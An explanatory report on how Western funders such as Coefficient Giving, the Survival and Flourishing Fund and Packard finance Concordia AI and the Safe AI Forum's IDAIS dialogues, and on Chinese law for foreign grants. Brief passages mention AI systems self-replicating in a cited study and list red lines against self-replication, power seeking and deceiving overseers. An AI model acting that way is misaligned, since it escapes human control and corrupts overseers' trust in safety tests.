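# Western philanthropic funders of Chinese and China-focused AI safety organizations

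## The organizations that receive the money and the work they do

A few Western philanthropic funders pay for AI safety work that involves China. AI safety here means research and policy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse or loss of human control. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, a US organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so older grants appear under that name. Most of the money Coefficient Giving directs has long come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant recommendations for other donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

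Much of this money moves through recommended grants, in which an adviser such as Coefficient Giving investigates an organization and proposes a sum, and a donor or foundation pays it. A public grant page may therefore show the adviser's name even though the money came from someone else.

Only some of the recipients are Chinese organizations. Concordia AI is one, with its headquarters in Beijing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, run by an American nonprofit. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank with a China AI Initiative, studies China from outside.

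These categories overlap in practice. Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's initiative, also convenes "Track 2" dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not represent their governments, according to the author note to Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Carnegie has also published jointly with Concordia AI, according to Yaqi Li's 2026 prize essay in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Li also includes an older forum, the dialogue on AI and international security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in October 2019 and have continued for twelve rounds. The distinction still matters for tracing funding, because a grant to Carnegie or to the organizers of IDAIS goes to an American nonprofit, whereas foreign money for a group inside mainland China has to satisfy Chinese law.

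### Concordia AI

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI governance, according to his Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) profile, *Brian TSE* (2025). In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he said he went from deep learning hardware at Tsinghua to a policy affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and consulted for OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He said he founded Concordia AI "around that time" but gave no year. GovAI's affiliate page, *Brian Tse*, lists him as head of "Concordia Consulting", which looks like an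 earlier name for the same organization.

Kwan Yee Ng is the other figure foreign readers are likely to come across. According to her Oxford profile, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she worked with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University before joining Concordia AI, where she has managed its dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and Track II dialogues. She also helped write the international scientific report on AI safety that followed the first of those summits. By October 2025 she was Head of International AI Governance, according to an event listing, Luma's *AI Governance in Singapore*, which also lists Singapore as the location of the organization's second office.

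Tse calls Concordia AI an independent social enterprise and divides its work into three parts. First, its staff advise government bodies and sit on national committees that write technical standards. Second, they work directly with Chinese AI developers on safety practices. Third, they organize international exchange, including an AI safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025. When the podcast's host suggested that Concordia AI might be the Chinese counterpart of FAR.AI, a Western AI safety nonprofit, Tse agreed that the missions had much in common but pointed to Concordia AI's role in national policy and standards.

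The work with developers has produced the most technical output. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the podcast's notes describe as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. Concordia AI's staff also contributed to a follow-up report that evaluated more than 20 models across seven areas of risk. There is also an online platform for monitoring such risks, which includes tests of whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biological requests.

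Foreign readers mostly know the organization through its English-language reports. *State of AI Safety in China* appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and a companion report covers Singapore. The China reports cover regulation, technical research and public opinion. Tse said the latest one documented around 31 groups in China that had published several papers on AI safety, with Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong as the leading cities.

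Between reports, Concordia AI publishes a newsletter, AI Safety in China. Its twenty-third issue, from late 2025, is fairly typical. It summarizes speeches by Chinese leaders, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law and a new standard for responding to AI emergencies, with a short assessment of each. According to the newsletter, the revised law creates no new binding obligations for AI developers, and the emergency standard does not mention losing control of an AI system. The issue also summarizes Chinese technical papers, including a Shanghai AI Laboratory study in which more than half of 21 language models showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication" in staged scenarios. Much of this material is otherwise available only in Chinese or in scattered preprints. Concordia AI takes part in the standards system it reports on, which gives it good access but also some interest in how that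 system looks from abroad.

### The Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) runs the IDAIS meetings. SAIF's *Our mission* describes it as a US 501(c)(3) nonprofit. It can be mistaken for a Chinese organization because its best-known work is bringing Chinese and Western scientists together, and two of its meetings took place in China.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the first IDAIS meeting in 2023 and then founded SAIF to continue the series. Heide had been a research scholar at GovAI, working on Chinese AI progress and policy, and before that had researched Chinese technology policy at Sinolytics, Trivium China and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, according to FAR.AI's profile *Fynn Heide*. McGurk had led an engineering team at Meta that worked on data transparency and academic partnerships, and before that had been a consultant at Deloitte, according to FAR.AI's profile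 *Conor McGurk*.

SAIF began as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, meaning that FAR.AI received and managed money for SAIF while it was not yet a separate legal entity. A donor who wanted to support the dialogues in this period would have had to pay FAR.AI, so a grant record may name FAR.AI as the recipient.

FAR.AI's pages give different dates for the end of the arrangement. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the spin-out to the second half of 2024. The formal announcement, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), came on May 1, 2025, and explains that SAIF obtained charitable status before the two teams transferred its activities out of FAR.AI. The dates could both be right if the separation took some months. The two organizations remained linked through Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

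Besides holding meetings, SAIF conducts research, advises other nonprofits and runs workshops. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a listing for research fellows, proposes projects on how countries might report AI incidents to one another, investigate them jointly, and verify that each side is keeping an agreement. In March 2026 SAIF's researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate the most advanced models. People also seem to move between SAIF and Concordia AI. The MATS listing labels one mentor, Yawen Duan, as Concordia AI but also describes him as a senior researcher at SAIF. Tse signed the statement from the 2025 IDAIS meeting. Contacts like these are normal in such a small field and do not mean that the two are a single organization.

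### How an IDAIS meeting works

Four scientists convened the first meeting and are still listed at the head of the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The most recent of the five meetings was held at the Royal Society in London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

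| Place | Date | Partner organizations | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Shared risks, registration and audits of advanced models |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
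| Shanghai | July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and human control |
| London | April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

A meeting lasts two to four days, and the scientists usually settle their text before outsiders hear it. In Beijing they spent the first day presenting research agendas and discussing possible regulation, and finished with a consensus statement. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organizers' impression and does not commit the officials to anything. In Venice the scientists also wrote their text first, then presented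 it to policy experts and former heads of state, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined for the later part and is listed as a signatory. Neither press release names a drafter or explains how participants resolve disputes over wording, so it is unclear what either side gave up to reach consensus.

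The talks remain unofficial, but some participants work close to the state or build the systems under discussion. The mix of people changed quickly. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the release from the first meeting, lists 19 signatories, four of them from institutions in mainland China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organizers' page for the Beijing meeting five months later, lists 24, including 13 based in China. The newcomers included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Shanghai list adds an Anthropic researcher, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body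 with direct ties to the government.

### What the scientists agreed in Beijing

The Beijing statement of March 2024 is the best one to read closely because the later meetings build on it. The earlier Ditchley statement had called for "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but did not specify the lines. The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists five and describes the list as non-exhaustive.

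- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
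- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

The wording leaves a good deal open. The rule on self-improvement permits AI to help build better AI as long as people approve and assist. The rules set no thresholds for "unduly" or "substantially". The cyberattack rule covers attacks that a system carries out autonomously, so it seems to exclude attacks in which a person directs an AI tool step by step. The deception rule supports the others, because tests for other dangers are unreliable if a system can consistently fool the people running them.

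To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would align their rules with one another, and access to global markets would depend on those rules passing an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a line, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The signatories also repeated a demand from Ditchley that AI developers spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and they made the same request of government funders. The statement is not binding, and only states can create the international audit regime it describes.

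Later statements proposed mechanisms that the earlier ones lacked. In Venice the signatories proposed agreements for international emergencies, a requirement that developers present a safety case before deploying models above set thresholds, and research into ways for states to check one another's claims. In Shanghai they called for red lines that outsiders can verify and an international body to coordinate standards. The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more urgent, and deals with people who use AI to attack, whom the Beijing rule on cyberattacks largely missed. It calls on governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, backed by a legal compact. It also predicts that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

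## Who has funded the dialogues, how much, and who decided

Public records show at least $2,697,513 in grants for the Safe AI Forum since late 2023, from three funders. Good Ventures lists two grants that Open Philanthropy recommended before it became Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists two more, both funded by Jaan Tallinn. The California-based Packard Foundation, which Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard and his wife Lucile set up, lists the remaining two in its database entry *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

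| Source of the money | Adviser or route | Date | Amount | Recipient on record | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, apparently | Open Philanthropy | Listed under December 2023 | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Safe AI Forum | Work on AI policy |
| Jaan Tallinn | SFF Initiative Committee | 2024 | $500,000 | Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | General support of IDAIS |
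| Jaan Tallinn | SFF regular round | 2024 | $580,000 | FAR AI, Inc. | General support of the Safe AI Forum |
| Packard Foundation | None | 2025 | $300,000 | Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | None | 2026 | $150,000 | Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute | Core support for IDAIS |

Open Philanthropy gave about 43 percent of the known money, Tallinn 40 percent and Packard 17 percent. Tallinn's $580,000 grant is easy to miss because SFF filed it under the organization's name, with FAR.AI as the receiving charity, but filed his $500,000 grant under the name of the dialogues. Omitting the $580,000 would lower the total to $2,117,513.

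The $580,000 is the only SAIF money confirmed to have been on FAR.AI's books. The Open Philanthropy grants probably also went through FAR.AI, because *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* says the sponsorship began in 2023. But Good Ventures names only the Safe AI Forum, and the two grants share one listing date, so the timing of the second is somewhat uncertain.

Tallinn also gave FAR.AI itself $3,555,000 in general support through SFF's 2023 rounds. FAR.AI helped organize the first IDAIS meeting that October, so some of this money may have paid for the meeting. No record connects the money to the dialogues, so it does not belong in the total.

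### From investigation to payment at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving starts a grant with an investigation. Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes the investigation as a short, practical research project to decide whether to fund something and how much to give. Staff increasingly identify projects that should exist and then look for people to run them, rather than waiting for proposals.

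If the investigation supports making a grant, staff settle any legal restrictions on the money and send a formal recommendation to the body that would pay. According to Coefficient Giving's account of the process, Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally pays no grants itself. The payer may be an affiliate called Coefficient Giving Advisors, or Good Ventures, or an outside charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. Coefficient Giving has donor-advised funds at both of these charities. The money in such a fund already belongs to the charity, and the donor advises on where it should go. The payer does its own legal checks and may refuse to make the grant.

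Coefficient Giving reports in its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* that over 99 percent of the grants it recommended were eventually approved, so in practice the staff who write the recommendations decide which grants are made.

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser led the AI Governance & Policy team, and Emily Oehlsen and George Rosenfeld led the global catastrophic risks division that includes it. No public source connects any of the three to the SAIF grants, which were made more than two years before the advertisement that lists these roles.

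Coefficient Giving has since put Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, in charge of its US policy work, and Muehlhauser no longer runs its US AI policy portfolio. The change may have little effect on the dialogues, which are international. Coefficient Giving's profile of one recruit, *Ed Williams*, lists the job title "AI Governance & International Policy", which suggests that work outside the United States is now a separate area. It is not clear who makes the final decisions on China within that area.

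### Tallinn's two routes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn's two grants in 2024 went through very different procedures, although SFF organized both.

In the regular rounds, organizations apply for money and advisers called Recommenders review the applications. SFF calls this the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each Recommender estimates how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. For example, a Recommender might estimate that a small group would make much better use of its first $100,000 than of its next million. The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he wants to defer to each Recommender. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget among the Recommenders, and Tallinn can adjust the resulting amounts.

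Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a $580,000 grant recommendation for SAIF, its sixth-largest, in a round worth about $19 million. Twelve Recommenders took part, six on a main track and three each on tracks devoted to fairness and freedom. The main track recommended $545,000 for SAIF and the other two recommended nothing. Another $36,000 came from an artificial thirteenth Recommender, which SFF made by averaging the estimates of the other twelve. The two amounts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding.

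The same list has $40,000 in parentheses next to SAIF's total. This appears to be an advance that SFF had already paid through its "Speculation Grants" program. It is probably not extra money, since SFF's full list of grants also shows a total of $580,000.

Half of the Recommenders let SFF publish their names. Three of them sat on the main track: Scott Alexander, a blogger; Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and Deger Turan, head of the forecasting site Metaculus. SFF published the figures by track, so they don't show how any of the three rated SAIF.

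The Initiative Committee, which supplied the other $500,000, takes no applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, it consists of Tallinn, SFF advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters who can approve or reject a grant. The committee looks for groups that could advance priorities Tallinn and Critch wrote, and contacts them first. Outsiders can email suggestions, but the committee does not promise to read them.

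SAIF therefore received one grant after a competitive review and the other because people close to Tallinn wanted to support the dialogues. The two decisions are some evidence that interest in SAIF went beyond one adviser, but they are not independent, because Tallinn took part in both and funded both grants.

### The Packard Foundation

Much less is public about how Packard chose SAIF. Its database lists each grant's length (twelve months) and the program it came under, but does not name an officer for either grant or explain the decision.

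The first grant, in 2025, came under "Special Initiatives". The second came under programs for just societies and for democracy, rights and governance. That could mean the dialogues moved from a budget for unusual projects to one of the foundation's regular programs, but the second grant was half the size of the first. One-year grants make it hard for SAIF to book venues and invite senior scientists well in advance.

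### The reasons the funders give

None of these grant descriptions mentions China. Open Philanthropy's doesn't mention the dialogues either. It says only that the money is "to support its work on AI policy" and that the grants fall within Open Philanthropy's focus on risks from advanced AI, which is a standard sentence. The same wording appears in the list of related grants on an unconnected page, Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research*. Tallinn's grants are for general support, with no more specific purpose. Packard's second grant has the fullest description, which refers to leading scientists "from around the world" working together to reduce the risks of AI.

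In a 2026 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving sought a China specialist to look for ways to help people in China contribute to AI safety and to encourage "useful cooperation" with the West. It named IDAIS as an example of a forum for this. Candidates had to be fluent in Mandarin and have a strong background in China studies, particularly politics, policy, business, economics or recent history.

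This is good evidence of what Coefficient Giving wanted in 2026, and it shows that the organization still valued the dialogues more than two years after its only known grants to SAIF. It is weaker evidence of why Open Philanthropy paid in 2023. The earlier grantmakers did not publish their reasons, though they may well have been the same.

The advertisement also describes two aims that could conflict. A grant could help Chinese researchers do safety work without a Western partner, or it could pay for meetings that produce joint statements but little new research. IDAIS mostly serves the second aim. The specialist would presumably have had to decide how much money should go to each aim, which the advertisement does not specify.

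The newsletter ChinaTalk published *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026, at the start of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. It included a job notice in which ChinaTalk described Coefficient Giving as "set to fund more" work on the United States, China and AI. This is the newsletter's summary, and it gives no budget.

In the conversation that followed, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, said that funders who focus on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) tend to pay less attention to cyberattacks and lost jobs. He added that this way of thinking had spread far less in China than in Berkeley. If he is right, a specialist would have had to connect the risks the funder most wants to prevent with those Chinese officials most want to discuss. The London statement's focus on cyberattacks suggests that the gap between these priorities is narrower among the scientists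 at IDAIS.

### Whether anyone got the China post

Applications closed on May 24, 2026, but it is not publicly clear whether Coefficient Giving filled the post.

Two people who joined that spring have jobs that are easy to confuse. Ed Williams, the international policy recruit, arrived in May after working on data center policy in the British civil service and as a consultant at Boston Consulting Group. According to Coefficient Giving's profile, Pavan Chima, a former British diplomat and Amazon policy manager, started in April and gives geopolitical advice to the US policy team. Neither profile lists Mandarin or a background in China studies. Chima started before the deadline and Williams started in the same month as the deadline, so both are unlikely to have been hired through that round.

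The hiring round covered several teams, with no guarantee that every role would be filled. The division said staffing was its biggest constraint, ahead of money, so an unfilled post could hold back grants on China.

### How large the sums are by comparison

Coefficient Giving's AI Governance & Policy team moved over $140 million in 2025. Known grants to SAIF from all funders over about three years total less than 2 percent of that. The team could multiply its support for the dialogues several times over with little effect on its budget. The sum is more likely to be limited by how much SAIF can use, or by how highly the team rates it against other work, than by the team's budget.

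Open Philanthropy's grants to SAIF, totaling $1,167,513, were not unusual in size for a small policy organization. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,461,194 over two years for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, and $828,049 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analyzes technology and security for US policymakers, and China is one of its main subjects. It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, about 47 times the two grants to SAIF combined, and received more later. In its notice, ChinaTalk credits Coefficient Giving with having "created" the center, which fairly describes how important the money was, though Georgetown houses the center.

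Judging by its public grants, Open Philanthropy spent far more on helping American officials understand China than on meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The ratio is a poor measure of how much it values each because, unlike a series of meetings, a research center needs a large permanent staff.

The Oxford China Policy Lab, a group of researchers who study China's technology policy and its rivalry with the United States, first appears in Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) records in 2022, with a $10,000 grant. In SFF's 2026 round, Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder, and his share of the lab's grant was $1,246,000, more than both Open Philanthropy grants to SAIF combined. Some of Moskovitz's money for work on China therefore now goes through SFF.

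SAIF is absent from the 2025 and 2026 rounds. It may not have applied, or it may have applied and received nothing.

### What the public databases leave out

The total for SAIF is a minimum because none of the three funders offers a complete and current record. *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an older account of Open Philanthropy's methods, explains that the organization considered whether to publish a page only after approving a grant. If it chose to publish, its communications staff drafted the text, the grant's investigator approved it, and the recipient sometimes got to suggest changes. A grant can therefore exist without a page, and any page is a short text the funder wrote for the public, not the analysis behind the decision.

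Outsiders cannot check a claim about how much a funder spends on China against a list from which the funder may omit grants. This limits both critics who suspect hidden support and supporters who want to show that the sums are small. Part of Open Philanthropy's explanation was that some recipients asked it to wait until they had issued a press release or built a website. That explains delays but not grants that never appear. In this field, there could be a better reason for leaving a grant out permanently, since publicity might expose a Chinese participant to suspicion at home. Whether that has ever happened with a grant related to IDAIS is unknown.

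SFF's list of Initiative Committee grants ends in 2024 and includes a warning that later grants may be missing, so Tallinn could have supported the dialogues again without any public record yet. SFF's lists also record recommendations, and SFF cautioned in 2024 that a few of the recommended grants might not be made if Tallinn found them too difficult to complete.

SAIF probably has income that these databases do not show. The known grants fell from $1,167,513 in 2023 to $1,080,000 in 2024, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, but SAIF did not shrink in the same way. It became independent, held meetings in Shanghai and London, and took on research fellows, and $150,000 would cover only a small part of the cost of a staff and an international conference. SAIF may also have been spending earlier grants that were meant to last several years, and the organizations that hosted the meetings may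 have paid part of the cost. One of them, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, received $311,000 in general support from Tallinn in 2025, the year before it helped with the London meeting.

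## How Concordia AI is financed and what Chinese law allows

Concordia AI has no known public grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, and no known public breakdown of its income. The notes to Tse's 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution link to a hiring announcement from that fall. In July 2026 Concordia AI released a new edition of its annual report, held a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and launched the second version of its risk monitoring platform, according to the archive of its *AI Safety in China*. This work needs paid staff and a computing budget, so Concordia AI clearly has income, but the money could come from grants, consulting fees, government contracts or some mix of them.

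### What "independent social enterprise" means

Tse calls Concordia AI an "independent social enterprise", which describes its purpose better than its legal form. Chinese national law has no separate category for social enterprises, so an organization that uses the label may be a company or a registered nonprofit. The Bush China Foundation's profile of Tse calls Concordia AI a "Beijing-based startup", and the organization's earlier name was apparently Concordia Consulting. Both names suggest a company, but they are weak evidence because young nonprofits are also called startups and can charge for advice.

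A Chinese company can sell its services, pays tax on its profits and may distribute the rest to its owners. A charity must spend its assets on charitable purposes and is subject to the Charity Law of 2016. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), a 2023 amendment to that law added a statement that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A company is not subject to the Charity Law, but it has to find customers, and its legal form limits how it can receive foreign grants, as explained below.

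The word "independent" is harder to assess. Tse described Concordia AI's work for government bodies and AI developers without saying whether either group pays for it, and it is unknown whether any developer does. Fees from developers would be normal income for a consultancy, but they would also create a conflict of interest, because Concordia AI's monitoring platform compares the safety of developers' models. The platform covered 47 models by mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

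### Where Western grants might appear

Besides Coefficient Giving and SFF, possible Western sources include the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals and new projects, and the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy advise donors in the same field. It is unclear whether any of them has funded Concordia AI or another AI safety group in mainland China.

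A search of funders' records would need to cover at least three names: Concordia AI, Concordia Consulting and the Chinese name, 安远AI. It could still miss a grant if the recipient on paper was a fiscal sponsor (as FAR.AI was for the Safe AI Forum), a Chinese university, an individual researcher or a legal entity in Singapore, where Concordia AI has its second office.

Founders Pledge lists a $500,000 grant for a team at FAR.AI, which once hosted the dialogues. Counting this grant as China funding would be a mistake, because it appears in a discussion of AI systems that manipulate people and of how the European Union enforces its AI rules.

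If a search found no grants, that would be modest evidence that there were no large, publicly declared ones. It would not rule out unpublished grants, which Open Philanthropy's publication policy allowed, or a service contract that the payer never classed as a grant.

### What the Overseas NGO Law requires

China's Overseas NGO Law, in force since January 2017, restricts how foreign nonprofits can fund work in mainland China. It covers foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits based outside the mainland, including those in Hong Kong. The police administer it through the Ministry of Public Security and its provincial offices. A foreign nonprofit has two legal ways to fund work in the mainland.

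**A representative office** suits a nonprofit that plans to work in China for years. The nonprofit must have operated abroad for at least two years, and a Chinese body from an official list must agree to supervise it. It then applies to register with the police. Each year, the office submits a plan to its supervisor for approval and then files it with the police. It pays for its activities through a bank account declared to the police.

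**A temporary activity** requires a Chinese partner but no office. The partner must be a state body, a public institution such as a university, an official "people's organization" or a registered social organization. A company does not qualify. The partner obtains any approvals and files the activity with the police at least 15 days before it begins. The activity can last up to a year. As EconoTimes explains, the money must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. Within 30 days of the activity's end, the partner reports to the police on what happened and how it spent the money.

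A foreign nonprofit that uses neither route may not run activities in mainland China, or commission or fund someone there to run them on its behalf. Chinese organizations and individuals may not knowingly accept such money either. The police can stop the activity and confiscate the funds, and in serious cases they can detain those responsible for up to ten days.

Even registered foreign nonprofits may not carry out or fund political activities in China, and the law does not define "political" precisely. A technical test of a language model is probably easier to defend as nonpolitical than a campaign to change Chinese AI regulation.

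The law makes an exception for some academic exchange. When a foreign university or scientific institute works with a Chinese counterpart, other state rules apply. This matters in AI safety because much of the Chinese research takes place at universities. However, a private foundation cannot use the exception simply because its grant pays for science.

### A $200,000 grant to a Beijing group

Suppose a US foundation wants to give $200,000 to a small AI safety group in Beijing. The group would spend a year testing whether Chinese AI models help users plan biological attacks, then present the results at a workshop there.

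If the foundation already had a representative office, the office could pay the group from its declared account, provided its registered scope covered this work and its approved annual plan included the project. Without an office, the foundation would have to set one up. Its application could fail if no suitable body wanted to supervise a foreign funder of research on biological weapons and AI. Even if one agreed, opening and staffing an office would make little sense for a single grant of this size.

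A temporary activity is more practical. The foundation could ask a Beijing university to be its partner, and the university would file the project and receive the $200,000. The university could then hire the group to do the tests. If it kept 10 percent for administration (an invented figure), the group would get $180,000. The foundation's public record might name only the university, in which case searching it for the group would find nothing.

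This route depends heavily on the partner university, which might refuse because the subject is sensitive, fail to get approval from its superiors, or insist on controlling what the group publishes. If the work ran past a year, the partner would have to file again. The group could be the partner for its own grant only if it were a registered social organization or another eligible body, so Concordia AI could not do this if it is legally a company.

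The foundation might try to avoid all this by buying a $200,000 report from the group instead of making a grant. If the group is a company, selling a report is ordinary business, and a foreign company could buy one without coming under the Overseas NGO Law. A foundation is in a weaker position, because the law forbids it to commission activities in China as well as to donate for them. A contract for an existing report or a standard subscription would be easier to defend than one in which the foundation designed the project, chose the tests and paid for the workshop. Calling the arrangement "consulting" would not protect it if officials regarded it as a disguised grant.

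US tax law also requires a private foundation that gives money to a foreign company to make sure the company uses it for charitable purposes, obtain reports on the spending, and report the grant to the tax authorities. A payment that meets these requirements could still break Chinese law.

The foundation could also spend the money outside mainland China, for example by hosting the workshop in Singapore and paying for the Beijing researchers to attend. This is much simpler, but it would not cover the group's salaries in Beijing. Funding the work in Beijing through a Singapore nonprofit would not solve the problem, because that nonprofit would also be an overseas NGO under Chinese law.

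The Safe AI Forum's meetings fit this pattern. Most took place in Europe, and the two in mainland China had Chinese partner institutions, as the law requires for temporary activities. It is not publicly known whether anyone filed those two meetings under the law or who paid which bills.

### Who pays for AI safety inside China

Most AI safety researchers in China do not need a foreign grant because they already work for a university, a state-backed laboratory or a company. Concordia AI's July 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write about one in ten of the papers. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

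Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as "state-backed". 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* names the Ministry of Science and Technology as the Beijing academy's backer. State backing does not show how much of a laboratory's budget goes to safety, since these laboratories also build AI systems.

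The founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) include all three laboratories, Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association's origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. Their cause gained standing when prominent Chinese figures took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

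The association's budget is unclear, but it can do a good deal without a large one because its members have staff and premises. In July 2026 it organized a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on AI and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists the university's Center for International Security and Strategy among the co-hosts. The co-hosts may have shared the cost, but their being listed as hosts does not confirm it.

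The same question arises for a new AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, which announced the launch in Chinese on July 21, 2026. The hub is called 清智人工智能安全枢纽, roughly the "Qingzhi AI Safety Hub". The host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch. According to the notes to the show's episode on the trip, the founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing, and the hub wants to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers. Speakers named as models Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two nonprofit centers where safety researchers work together.

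The notes do not name a funder. Given Tsinghua's role, the money most likely comes from the university or the government, though companies or private donors could also be paying. If a Western foundation wanted to pay for visiting researchers, Tsinghua could in principle serve as the Chinese partner for a temporary activity. A small independent group would have to find an institution willing to serve as the partner.

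### Whether independent researchers have "basically no money"

In an essay for ChinaTalk on October 5, 2026, Nick Corvino argued that independent AI safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Corvino studies China, AI and biosecurity as a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment and used to be a policy analyst at ChinaTalk, according to Carnegie's page *Nick Corvino*. EconoTimes summarizes part of his argument as saying that this work has little philanthropic funding and few established full-time jobs. He also argues that the rules for nonprofits favor work inside existing institutions, while commercial safety firms depend on customers who are willing to pay.

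Concordia AI's count supports Corvino on institutions, since about 71 percent of the key groups are at universities. The other eight are not necessarily independent, because state-backed laboratories and companies also publish safety research. But the count gives little information about funding. It is based on publications, so an independent group without the money to produce papers would probably not be listed. Testing Corvino's claim would require budgets, salaries and the number of full-time posts outside institutions. EconoTimes notes that the available figures do not show how much independent groups receive.

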